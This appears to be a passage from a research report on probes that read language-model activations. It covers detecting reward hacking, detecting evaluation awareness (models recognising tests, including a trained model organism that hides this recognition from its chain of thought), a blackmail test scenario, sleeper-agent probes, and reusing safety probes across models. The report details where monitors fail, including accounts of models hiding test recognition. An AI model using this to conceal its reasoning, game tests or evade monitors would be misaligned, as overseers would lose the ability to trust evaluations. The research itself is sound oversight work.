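| Forbids hard-coding | General | 0 | 1 | 0 |
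| Allows hard-coding | Hard-coded | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Allows hard-coding | General | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test uses only tasks where hard-coding is forbidden, and there all three probes have an AUROC of 1. To distinguish them, we can measure how much more the instruction changes the score of the hard-coded program than that of the general one:

[s(forbidden, hard-coded) − s(allowed, hard-coded)] − [s(forbidden, general) − s(allowed, general)].

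The result is 0 for the first two probes and 4 for the probe that detects violations. Goodfire's internet passages can't distinguish these probes, because they show that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating but don't test whether permission changes its response to the same code.

Researchers could also vary what the model believes about its grader. OpenAI has used a similar design to measure whether models seek reward. It trained one copy of a model on documents saying that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that EU law requires ordinary for-loops. It trained another copy on the reverse, then compared how often the copies used each style. To test a probe, researchers could feed both copies the same code and check whether the probe's score depends on the code or on what each copy has learned about the grader and the law.

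Even a probe that passed these tests wouldn't show that the model uses the information when it decides to hack. In the small arithmetic experiment, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of only 0.565, and the signal became strong only once the model had started writing the copied answer. The model may have represented the copying without having planned it. To test whether the probe's direction influences the decision, researchers would have to remove it from the activations while the model works and see whether hacking falls. They would also need to remove random directions of the same size for comparison, and check that the model could still solve problems honestly, since damaging its ability to write code would reduce hacking too.

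## Detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested

Developers test a model to learn how it will behave in ordinary use. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the results are misleading. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

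Developers usually measure evaluation awareness with a text monitor that searches the chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This misses models that recognise tests without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by AISI of two Claude models. When AISI asked about an interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only those remarks would have suggested that recognition had fallen.

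The drop in remarks doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model was hiding anything. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a review published on LessWrong, predicts that future Opus models will mention tests less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because the fact will be too obvious to mention. The 45.5% figure is also hard to interpret, because the question itself may have suggested the idea of a test. A probe could in principle avoid both problems by reading the model's activations during the task, without asking it anything.

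It is also unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing remarks about testing in the chain of thought changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite experiments in which such edits had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

### The first probes

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Their main training set consists of questions to the model, such as whether it is aware that it is being evaluated, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. They filled in each answer in turn, recorded the activation at the answer letter and used the mean-difference method to get a direction.

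Nguyen and colleagues tested the direction on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains 200 prompts typical of testing and 200 typical of deployment. The probe's scores, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. The probe had an advantage over these baselines because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best of 80 layers.

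Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as tests, 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-playing prompts and 37% of a set called AI Liar. They took this to suggest that models may recognise many safety tests. However, they noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe misclassified some users' maths questions as tests.

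The probe's direction had little influence on behaviour in their one experiment on this. Instructing Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding the direction to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same training questions and the same part of SAD on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size according to a power law. For each model, they used the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.3, which means the ranking was mostly backwards, counted as much as 0.7. They also excluded the Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, saying these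 might have been trained on benchmark data.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and did not find a power law. The Qwen scores rose from 0.711 for the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. The larger Gemma model was also worse at classifying the prompts when asked directly, with 51% accuracy compared with 77% for the smaller model. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the SAD prompts.

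The probe with the highest AUROC in Manek's study, 0.873, was on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. When asked directly, this model gave a usable answer to 60% of the prompts, and its answers were right about half the time. A probe that works best on such a weak model may be detecting a simple difference between the two sets of prompts.

SAD is still used for this purpose. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) builds a probe for the reasoning model QwQ-32B from 280 of the 400 prompts and holds out the other 120. It balances the order of the answer options so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the letter A or B, but this doesn't remove any other shortcuts in SAD.

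### Separating format from context

Benchmark questions differ from ordinary requests in their layout as well as their purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, by Viliana Devbunova, varies the two separately, which gives four kinds of prompt. The standard probe was trained only on the first and third rows of the table below, as in most earlier work. The paired probe was trained on all four. The percentages are the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

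| Context and format | Source of the prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | Opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | Users' first messages in ShareGPT, a collection of real chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

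If all four kinds of prompt are equally common, the standard probe distinguishes tests from ordinary use with 51% accuracy, which is about chance, but detects benchmark format with 98% accuracy.

Devbunova checked several other explanations. The standard probe couldn't have learned to use length, because its two training sets had closely matched lengths. Formal wording wasn't responsible either, because the probe still classified almost all the ShareGPT messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout. Some benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included an answer, which lowered the measured error. Removing these answers raised it from 55–70% to about 94%.

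The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. Two of the four kinds of prompt are stand-ins. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue comes from a benchmark, but without the rest of the dialogue or the question it is just a line of conversation. A probe that flags all of these lines has more likely learned what MuTual looks like than detected the model recognising a test. It could also have learned to tell genuine benchmark questions from the DeepSeek-V3 rewrites that make up the fourth set. The probe's training and test examples came from the same four sources, so the test could not expose either shortcut.

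Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test. Nguyen and colleagues found high rates on deception prompts, but their models, probes and prompts were all different. The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, so it can't show whether a reasoning model realises partway through that it is being tested.

### Comparing the probe with the model's remarks

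Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and turned on reasoning where it was available. They built their probes from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then tested whether the probes could separate WildChat conversations from prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, but the two sources differ in more than whether the model is being tested.

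GPT-5.4 also rated each model's replies to 1,000 MASK prompts for signs that the model knew it was being tested. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The probe scores hardly tracked these ratings, with a rank correlation (0 for unrelated orderings, 1 for identical ones) that never exceeded 0.19.

With so few remarks, though, even a perfect probe would get a low correlation. If a share p of the replies contains a remark and the probe ranks all of them above the rest, the correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.3%, so the highest possible correlation is 0.39. The probe at the best layer reached 0.19, and a random direction reached 0.13. The probe was therefore weak, but less weak than a correlation of 0.19 would normally imply.

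Disagreement between the probe and the remarks could mean that the models often recognised tests without mentioning them, or that the probe was measuring something else. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know for each prompt whether the model recognised a test.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To get a visible sign of when a model recognises a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model organism from the reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B. The organism adds the symbol § to its answer when it believes a prompt is a test, but avoids mentioning tests in its chain of thought.

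The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add § whenever they classify a prompt as a test. The documents describe this behaviour in general terms, without a fixed trigger, so the model has to infer which prompts are tests. After this stage, the model used the symbol but also reasoned at length about whether to use it.

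To remove that reasoning, the researchers collected the model's answers to benchmark prompts and WildChat messages. They kept only the benchmark answers that used the symbol and the WildChat answers that didn't. They then had DeepSeek V4 Pro delete any discussion of tests or the symbol from the reasoning. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 edited examples, then trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the edited version over the original. In half of these pairs, they also made the rejected answer use the symbol wrongly.

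Across 16 sets of prompts, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned being in an evaluation fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The share that described the prompt as a test question fell from 10.1% to 3.4%. The organism's use of the marker depended strongly on what its system prompt said. The table shows the share of answers with a marker when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, and when it also said whether this was an evaluation:

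| Prompts | X100 only | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated workplaces) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

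If the marker responded only to benchmark format, changing a sentence in the system prompt wouldn't change it this much. Unlike the prompt's source or a follow-up question, the marker also labels the model's own judgement of a particular prompt during the run that the probe reads.

### How ten probes and two other methods did

The probes had to predict from earlier activations whether a marker would appear. All ten were built on the original model, so they couldn't learn to detect the marker itself. Four were mean-difference directions computed from prompts that state the situation outright, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. The other six were trained on the original model's reasoning, at the token just before a sentence that mentioned being evaluated or facing a test question.

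Donnelly and colleagues also tested two methods that turn activations into words. The first, a Jacobian Lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. The researchers used it to compare words about evaluation with words about deployment. The second, an Activation Oracle, is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. The researchers asked the Oracle whether the original model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

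The table gives AUROC at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts, which was the best position overall for all three methods. EvalAwareBench consists of harmful requests to which researchers can add or remove cues that suggest a test:

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from 16 prompt pairs | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
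| Probe from either kind of remark | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best Jacobian Lens score | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best Activation Oracle score | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The probe trained on either kind of remark was the best of the ten at this position. No method did reliably better than chance on Triggers. The medians for the lens and the oracle are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle and picked the best after seeing the results.

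The 0.931 on BBH is weaker evidence than it appears, because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe could therefore score highly by detecting which kind of problem the model had received.

Even the median of 0.661 may be due to chance. The researchers used the same procedure to choose layers for 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. They took the 95th percentile of these directions' scores on each benchmark, and the median of the four percentiles was 0.692. This is a demanding comparison, since a single unrelated direction would seldom score that well on all four benchmarks. But it shows how easily an unrelated direction can appear to work on one of them.

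### Probes, marker or model?

The poor results could come from the probes, from the marker or from applying the probes to a retrained model.

The marker doesn't capture every kind of recognition. When the original model had described a prompt as a test question, the organism marked its answer to the same prompt 72% of the time, compared with 17% for other prompts. When the original model had remarked that the user might be testing it, the organism marked its answer 11% of the time, compared with 24% for other prompts. A probe that correctly detected suspicion about the user would therefore score badly. But this can't fully explain the low scores, because the two probes trained only on remarks about test questions had medians of 0.642 and 0.477.

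A missing marker can also be misleading. In the simulated workplaces, the organism almost never used the marker, even with a sentence in the system prompt stating that it was under evaluation. It had presumably read that sentence, so the likelier explanation is that it hadn't learned to use the marker in such unfamiliar settings.

Some labels may also be largely random. The researchers used one answer per prompt as the label because the overall share of marked answers was stable when they sampled eight times. But the overall share can be stable even if individual prompts get different labels each time. If each of 200 prompts had an 11.9% chance of a marker on every run, the share would vary between samples by about 2.3 percentage points. On EvalAwareBench, the share averaged 11.9% and varied by 1.9 points, so many of these labels might change on a second run, which would limit how well any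 probe could do. On BBH, the share varied by only 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 for purely random labels, so those labels are much more consistent. These estimates are rough because they rely on only eight samples. Labelling each prompt with its rate of marked answers over many runs would reduce the problem.

The probes may also have performed worse because they were applied to a retrained model. In Heidari and colleagues' Olmo models, the direction turned by 34 to 44 degrees between the base model and the first stage of fine-tuning, then hardly changed. Qwen3.5-27B had already been through such training, but Donnelly and colleagues trained it further on the behaviour the probes were meant to detect. The retrained model's responses were also often two to five times shorter than the original model's.

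Some evidence suggests that the old directions are still meaningful in the organism. Adding the direction from the 16 prompt pairs to its activations raised the share of marked HarmBench answers from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these opposite effects. A direction can influence a behaviour without predicting it, for example if other differences between prompts move the activation further along that direction than recognition does.

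A clearer test would adapt Checkervarty's check by training new probes on the organism's own activations, with the marker as the label, and testing them on whole benchmarks left out of training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) did something similar with models trained to conceal a concept, and found that probes fitted to the fine-tuned models' activations could identify the concept. However, each of those models conceals the same concept in every conversation, so a probe could succeed by identifying the model. Whether a model recognises a test varies from prompt to prompt, which makes this recognition harder to detect.

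Donnelly and colleagues' results are good evidence against using a ready-made probe to certify that a model hasn't recognised a test, but they don't show that a better probe is impossible.

### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic took a different approach when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. On a scale where guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1, their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Researchers using the method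 don't have to label examples of evaluation awareness or decide in advance what to look for.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

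To measure this systematically, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript, had another model check them for signs of evaluation awareness, and flagged the transcript if any description showed such signs. They had no ground truth to compare the results with, so they checked whether the number of flags changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than on real use, and it fell when they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. The rewriting is the stronger check because it keeps much of the scenario the same. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, so a flag can come from the subject of a conversation as well as from the model's view of its own situation.

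The descriptions often contain false details, such as a historical figure who doesn't appear in the text, and this didn't improve with training. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they then check by other means. The method also takes far more computation than a probe, since a copy of the model has to write several sentences for every activation it describes, so it is better suited to audits than to monitoring every conversation. Anthropic has released autoencoders for several open models, so researchers could try the method on a model organism like Donnelly and colleagues' and compare the descriptions with the markers.

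## Reusing a probe on another model

A developer who replaces a model has three options for each of its probes. The easiest is to apply the old probe unchanged, but this only works if the new model's activations have the same length and store the property in roughly the same direction. The second is to realign the probe by running the same unlabelled texts through both models and using the pairs of activations to learn a mapping between the two models' activations. The third is to retrain the probe on labelled examples from the new model.

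Retraining a probe takes little work when the labels describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful, because the developer only has to run the old examples through the new model. If the labels describe what the old model did or represented as true, the developer has to collect them again for the new model.

### From a base model to its reasoning successor

Tsatsos tested the first option using four base models, which are trained only to predict text. Each base model has two successors, a reasoning model and a chat model. DeepSeek made the reasoning model by distillation, which here means training the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The base model's developer released the chat model.

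The probes detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained them on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts built around the same alarming words, and always tested them on types of prompt absent from training. The angle in the table is between the base model's and the successor's safety directions, each found by the mean-difference method:

| Base model | AUROC on base | Successor | Old probe | Retrained probe | Angle |
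|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Reasoning | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Reasoning | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Reasoning | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

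On the successor models, the old probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 compared with the base models, even though the safety direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Retraining the probe would have added 0.006 to 0.033. The successors were slightly easier to probe than the base models, which helps explain why the old probe sometimes improved.

The angle was a poor predictor of how well the old probe worked. Tsatsos also computed 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between prompts that begin with "How" and those that don't. Distillation rotated these by similar amounts. A rotation of 30 degrees therefore seems normal for these models, and is not a sign that distillation has disturbed how they represent harm.

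### How much accuracy a rotation costs

Simple geometry shows why a turn of 30 degrees does little damage. Suppose the activations for harmless and harmful prompts form two round clouds, each with spread σ in every direction, whose centres are a distance D apart. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other separates the classes by D/σ, the distance between their average scores in units of the scores' spread.

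Now suppose the line between the centres turns by an angle θ and the probe stays where it was. The probe measures only the part of the distance that lies along its own direction, which is D cos θ. The spread of the scores is still σ because the clouds are round. The separation is therefore

(D cos θ)/σ = cos θ × D/σ,

so the old probe keeps a share cos θ of what a new probe would achieve. For 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, so the old probe loses only 13% of the separation.

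The loss in AUROC is even smaller. Under the bell-curve formula used earlier for lie detectors, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), a retrained probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a separation d of 2.33. Multiplying this by 0.87 gives 2.01, which lowers the AUROC only to 0.92. Even a 60-degree turn, which halves the separation, would leave an AUROC of 0.79.

Tsatsos converted the measured AUROCs into separations in the same way. On the four reasoning models, the old probe kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the retrained probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation happened in directions at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot change the score.

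How much separation a reused probe loses depends on how the activations are spread, and real activations aren't spread equally in all directions. Suppose the difference between the two classes' centres changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.58), a turn of 30 degrees. A probe that reads only the first coordinate still measures a difference of 1. If the activations are equally spread in both coordinates, a new probe could use the second to increase the separation to 1.16, so the old probe keeps 87% of the available separation. If the second coordinate is three times as spread out as the first, it is too noisy to help much. A new probe would then reach only 1.02, and the old one would keep 98%.

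The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each share is uncertain by at least 11 percentage points in either direction. On the chat models, the old probes kept more than the angle predicts in two families and less in the other two.

### What the experiment leaves open

These probes used activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and the models generated no text, so the probes were never applied to reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that a probe that filters requests can keep working when a base model becomes a reasoning model, but it doesn't test whether a probe can monitor the chain of thought. To do that, a probe trained on the base model would have to work on a new kind of text as well as a new model, because the base model never wrote such reasoning.

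Transfer also doesn't make a mediocre probe good. OR-Bench is the independent set of harmful and harmless requests mentioned earlier, on which the probes' lead over a text-only baseline shrank. Their AUROC on it was only 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, and it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on the reasoning models. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming; on the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68%. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's.

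Distillation is only one way to make a reasoning model. Many developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested the probes on one such model for each base model, and their AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But reinforcement learning had barely changed these models' activations. On the same prompt, the cosine between their activations and the base model's averaged at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. The results therefore don't show whether a probe would still work after the much heavier reinforcement learning used to make leading reasoning models.

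### Routine updates can do more damage

Fine-tuning sometimes breaks probes even when it changes the model much less than distillation does. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Some updates were quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others were LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model:

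| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

The damage varied greatly with the property being probed. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of those for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for separating harmful from harmless prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos used XSTest, so the stable results on distilled models may partly reflect an unusually robust probe. Probes for other properties may not transfer as well.

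The information usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also realigned the activations by running unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it under a lenient criterion, recovery of half the lost AUROC, but the probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the update.

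Restoring a probe's AUROC doesn't guarantee that its alarm threshold still works. In one case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), an unchanged probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the main tests. Realignment often left the false-positive rate wrong too, so the threshold needs a separate check after either method.

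The damage can also depend on which token the probe reads, as it did for the fine-tuned DeepSeek models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In the same study, Gongce Cao and colleagues also applied unchanged probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. At the last token of the request, the AUROC stayed above 0.998 in every version. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, probes on the versions that had become more willing to help with harmful requests kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. With the old threshold, these probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the last token of the request. The near-perfect figures are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different sources, but the difference between the two positions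 also held on other data.

### Unrelated models need a translation

A probe does not transfer to a model with a different base. In Anthropic's 2024 tests on its sleeper agents, a probe direction from one agent worked on agents with different hidden goals if they shared its base model, but not on agents with other bases. Recomputing the direction from each agent's own activations worked on every agent. This took only two short texts, so there was little reason to reuse the old direction.

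Probes moved directly between models trained from different random starting points probably fail because nothing in training makes the models store a property in the same coordinates. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the base model's coordinates and mostly keeps them. Probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B perform at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same length.

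That result comes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, in which Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos describe each text by how it relates to other texts. They choose a few hundred examples, called anchors, and run them through both models. For a new text, they measure the angle between its activation and each anchor's, and give the probe this list of angles instead of the activation.

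Suppose a new model stores the same two numbers as the old one but in the opposite order:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Text to score | (1, 1.73) | (1.73, 1) |
| Angles to the anchors | 60°, 15° | 60°, 15° |

The new model's activations have the same angles as the old model's, even though the activations themselves differ, so a probe trained on the old model's angles gives the same score on the new model. This holds for any rotation but fails if the new model stretches some coordinates more than others. For example, if the new model also doubled its first number, the angles would become 74° and 10°. Lee and Kondor's theorem on models with identical outputs allows such stretching, so it doesn't guarantee that angles will match. Experiments are needed to test whether they match closely enough.

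Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 131,072 numbers, and using 300 anchors reduces it to 300 angles. Moving the probe to a new model requires running the anchors through that model once, without any labels.

### How well anchored probes transfer

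Bakker and Louizos trained probes on several models and tested each on models it had not been trained on. The last column below gives the AUROC on a new model for the source probe that had transferred best among the other models:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
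| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Using angles lowered scores only slightly on the same model, and raised them on two of the five tasks. Moving a probe to another model barely lowered its score on MMLU but lowered it more on the safety tasks, especially at a 10% false-positive rate. The drop on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, came mostly from Llama-3.2-3B, which answered them worst. A probe trained on that model did well on it, but every probe trained on another model scored near chance. By contrast, on MMLU, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained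 on the larger model.

The maths result is the most relevant to monitoring reasoning, because the probe averaged activations over the first 128 tokens the model wrote. But when Bakker and Louizos moved it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, its AUROC was 0.524, barely above chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785, so the information was there in a form the transferred probe couldn't use. They point out that GPT-OSS was the only model in this test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network. The failure may also have occurred because the opening of a reasoning trace differs from the opening of an ordinary written solution, and results from one model can't show which of these matters.

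Bakker and Louizos also changed the model and the dataset together, using anchors and labels only from the original dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on a new model with | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Toxic-chat | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat | BeaverTails | 0.796 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.705 |

On the mathematics problems, the transferred probe scored 0.705, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe applied to the new dataset without changing models. The weak result on Toxic-chat may come from poor coverage. BeaverTails is a curated set of prompts, while Toxic-chat consists of real conversations, which were further from the nearest anchors. A developer could check those distances on unlabelled traffic before relying on a transferred probe.

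### Aligning only what the probes measure

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor argue that a probe can move between two models even if their activations don't fully match. For example, the toy lie detector from earlier in the report has the score 3x₁ + x₂ − 9, so it can't distinguish the activations (3, 1) and (2, 4), which both score 1. To reproduce this probe on another model, we only need to recover 3x₁ + x₂ from that model's activations.

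We can stack the weights of k probes into a matrix W with k rows. Two activations that differ by a vector v get the same score from every probe if Wv = 0. Lee and Kondor treat such activations as equivalent, which leaves a space of at most k dimensions that they call the probe-visible quotient. To reuse 11 probes on another model, we therefore need to match the two models in at most 11 dimensions out of several thousand. Lee and Kondor run unlabelled texts through both models and fit a linear map that matches their activations in this smaller space. They prove that two models whose probes can express the same set of concepts also have the same quotient, apart from the choice of coordinates.

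They moved 11 probes from Qwen2.5-7B to a smaller Qwen model, to Mistral-7B and, as a control, to a network with random weights. These are the AUROCs for five of the probes:

| Property | Original model | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
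| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most probes still worked on a model from a different family, but the jailbreak probe lost most of its usefulness. The average accuracy of a set of probes is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of any one of them.

Lee and Kondor say the main advantage of the smaller space is that it shows whether a new probe is covered. They left a probe for privacy violations out of the bank and found that only 1.4% of its direction lay within the space covered by the others. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.677 through the smaller space and 0.929 when they aligned the full activations. They regard such cases as silent failures of full alignment because nothing warned the developer that the bank didn't cover the probe, but "failure" is misleading because the probe worked well. For probes already in the bank, the two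 methods were equally accurate, so a developer moving a known set of probes can use either. A developer who later adds a probe would do better to include it in the bank and refit the map.

### Finding the rotation directly

The newest comparison favours a simpler method. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, run 600 ordinary sentences through both models and find the rotation R that brings the old activations aᵢ as close as possible to the new ones bᵢ, by minimising

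‖Ra₁ − b₁‖² + … + ‖Ra₆₀₀ − b₆₀₀‖².

If the old probe has weights w, the new one has weights Rw. In the toy model with swapped coordinates, R swaps the two weights. The new probe is an ordinary linear probe, so it takes no more compute to run than the old one.

Alpman and Altun tested rotated probes on 30 pairs drawn from six models. Rotation beat the anchor method of Bakker and Louizos by 0.11 AUROC with logistic regression and 0.19 with the mean-difference method. With the threshold set to flag 5% of XSTest's harmless prompts, the rotated mean-difference probe caught 81% of the harmful ones, compared with 41% for the anchor method and 86% for a probe trained on the new model.

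Maps more flexible than a rotation predicted the new model's activations better but transferred probes worse, even when fitted to 20,000 sentences. Unlike a rotation, they can reduce their error by shrinking directions along which ordinary sentences vary little, and a probe may rely on those directions. For a similar reason, the mean-difference method generally transferred better than logistic regression, which can put large weights on low-variation directions that differ between models. An earlier study, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), also used a learned map to transfer probes between two small Pythia models. The probes transferred reasonably well except on code and language identification, where retraining solved the problem.

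These results also come only from prompts, because Alpman and Altun turned reasoning off and read the activations at the last token before the answer. Their probes for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model) did much worse on documents of about 4,000 tokens, so probes may also do worse on long reasoning traces.

### When to retrain

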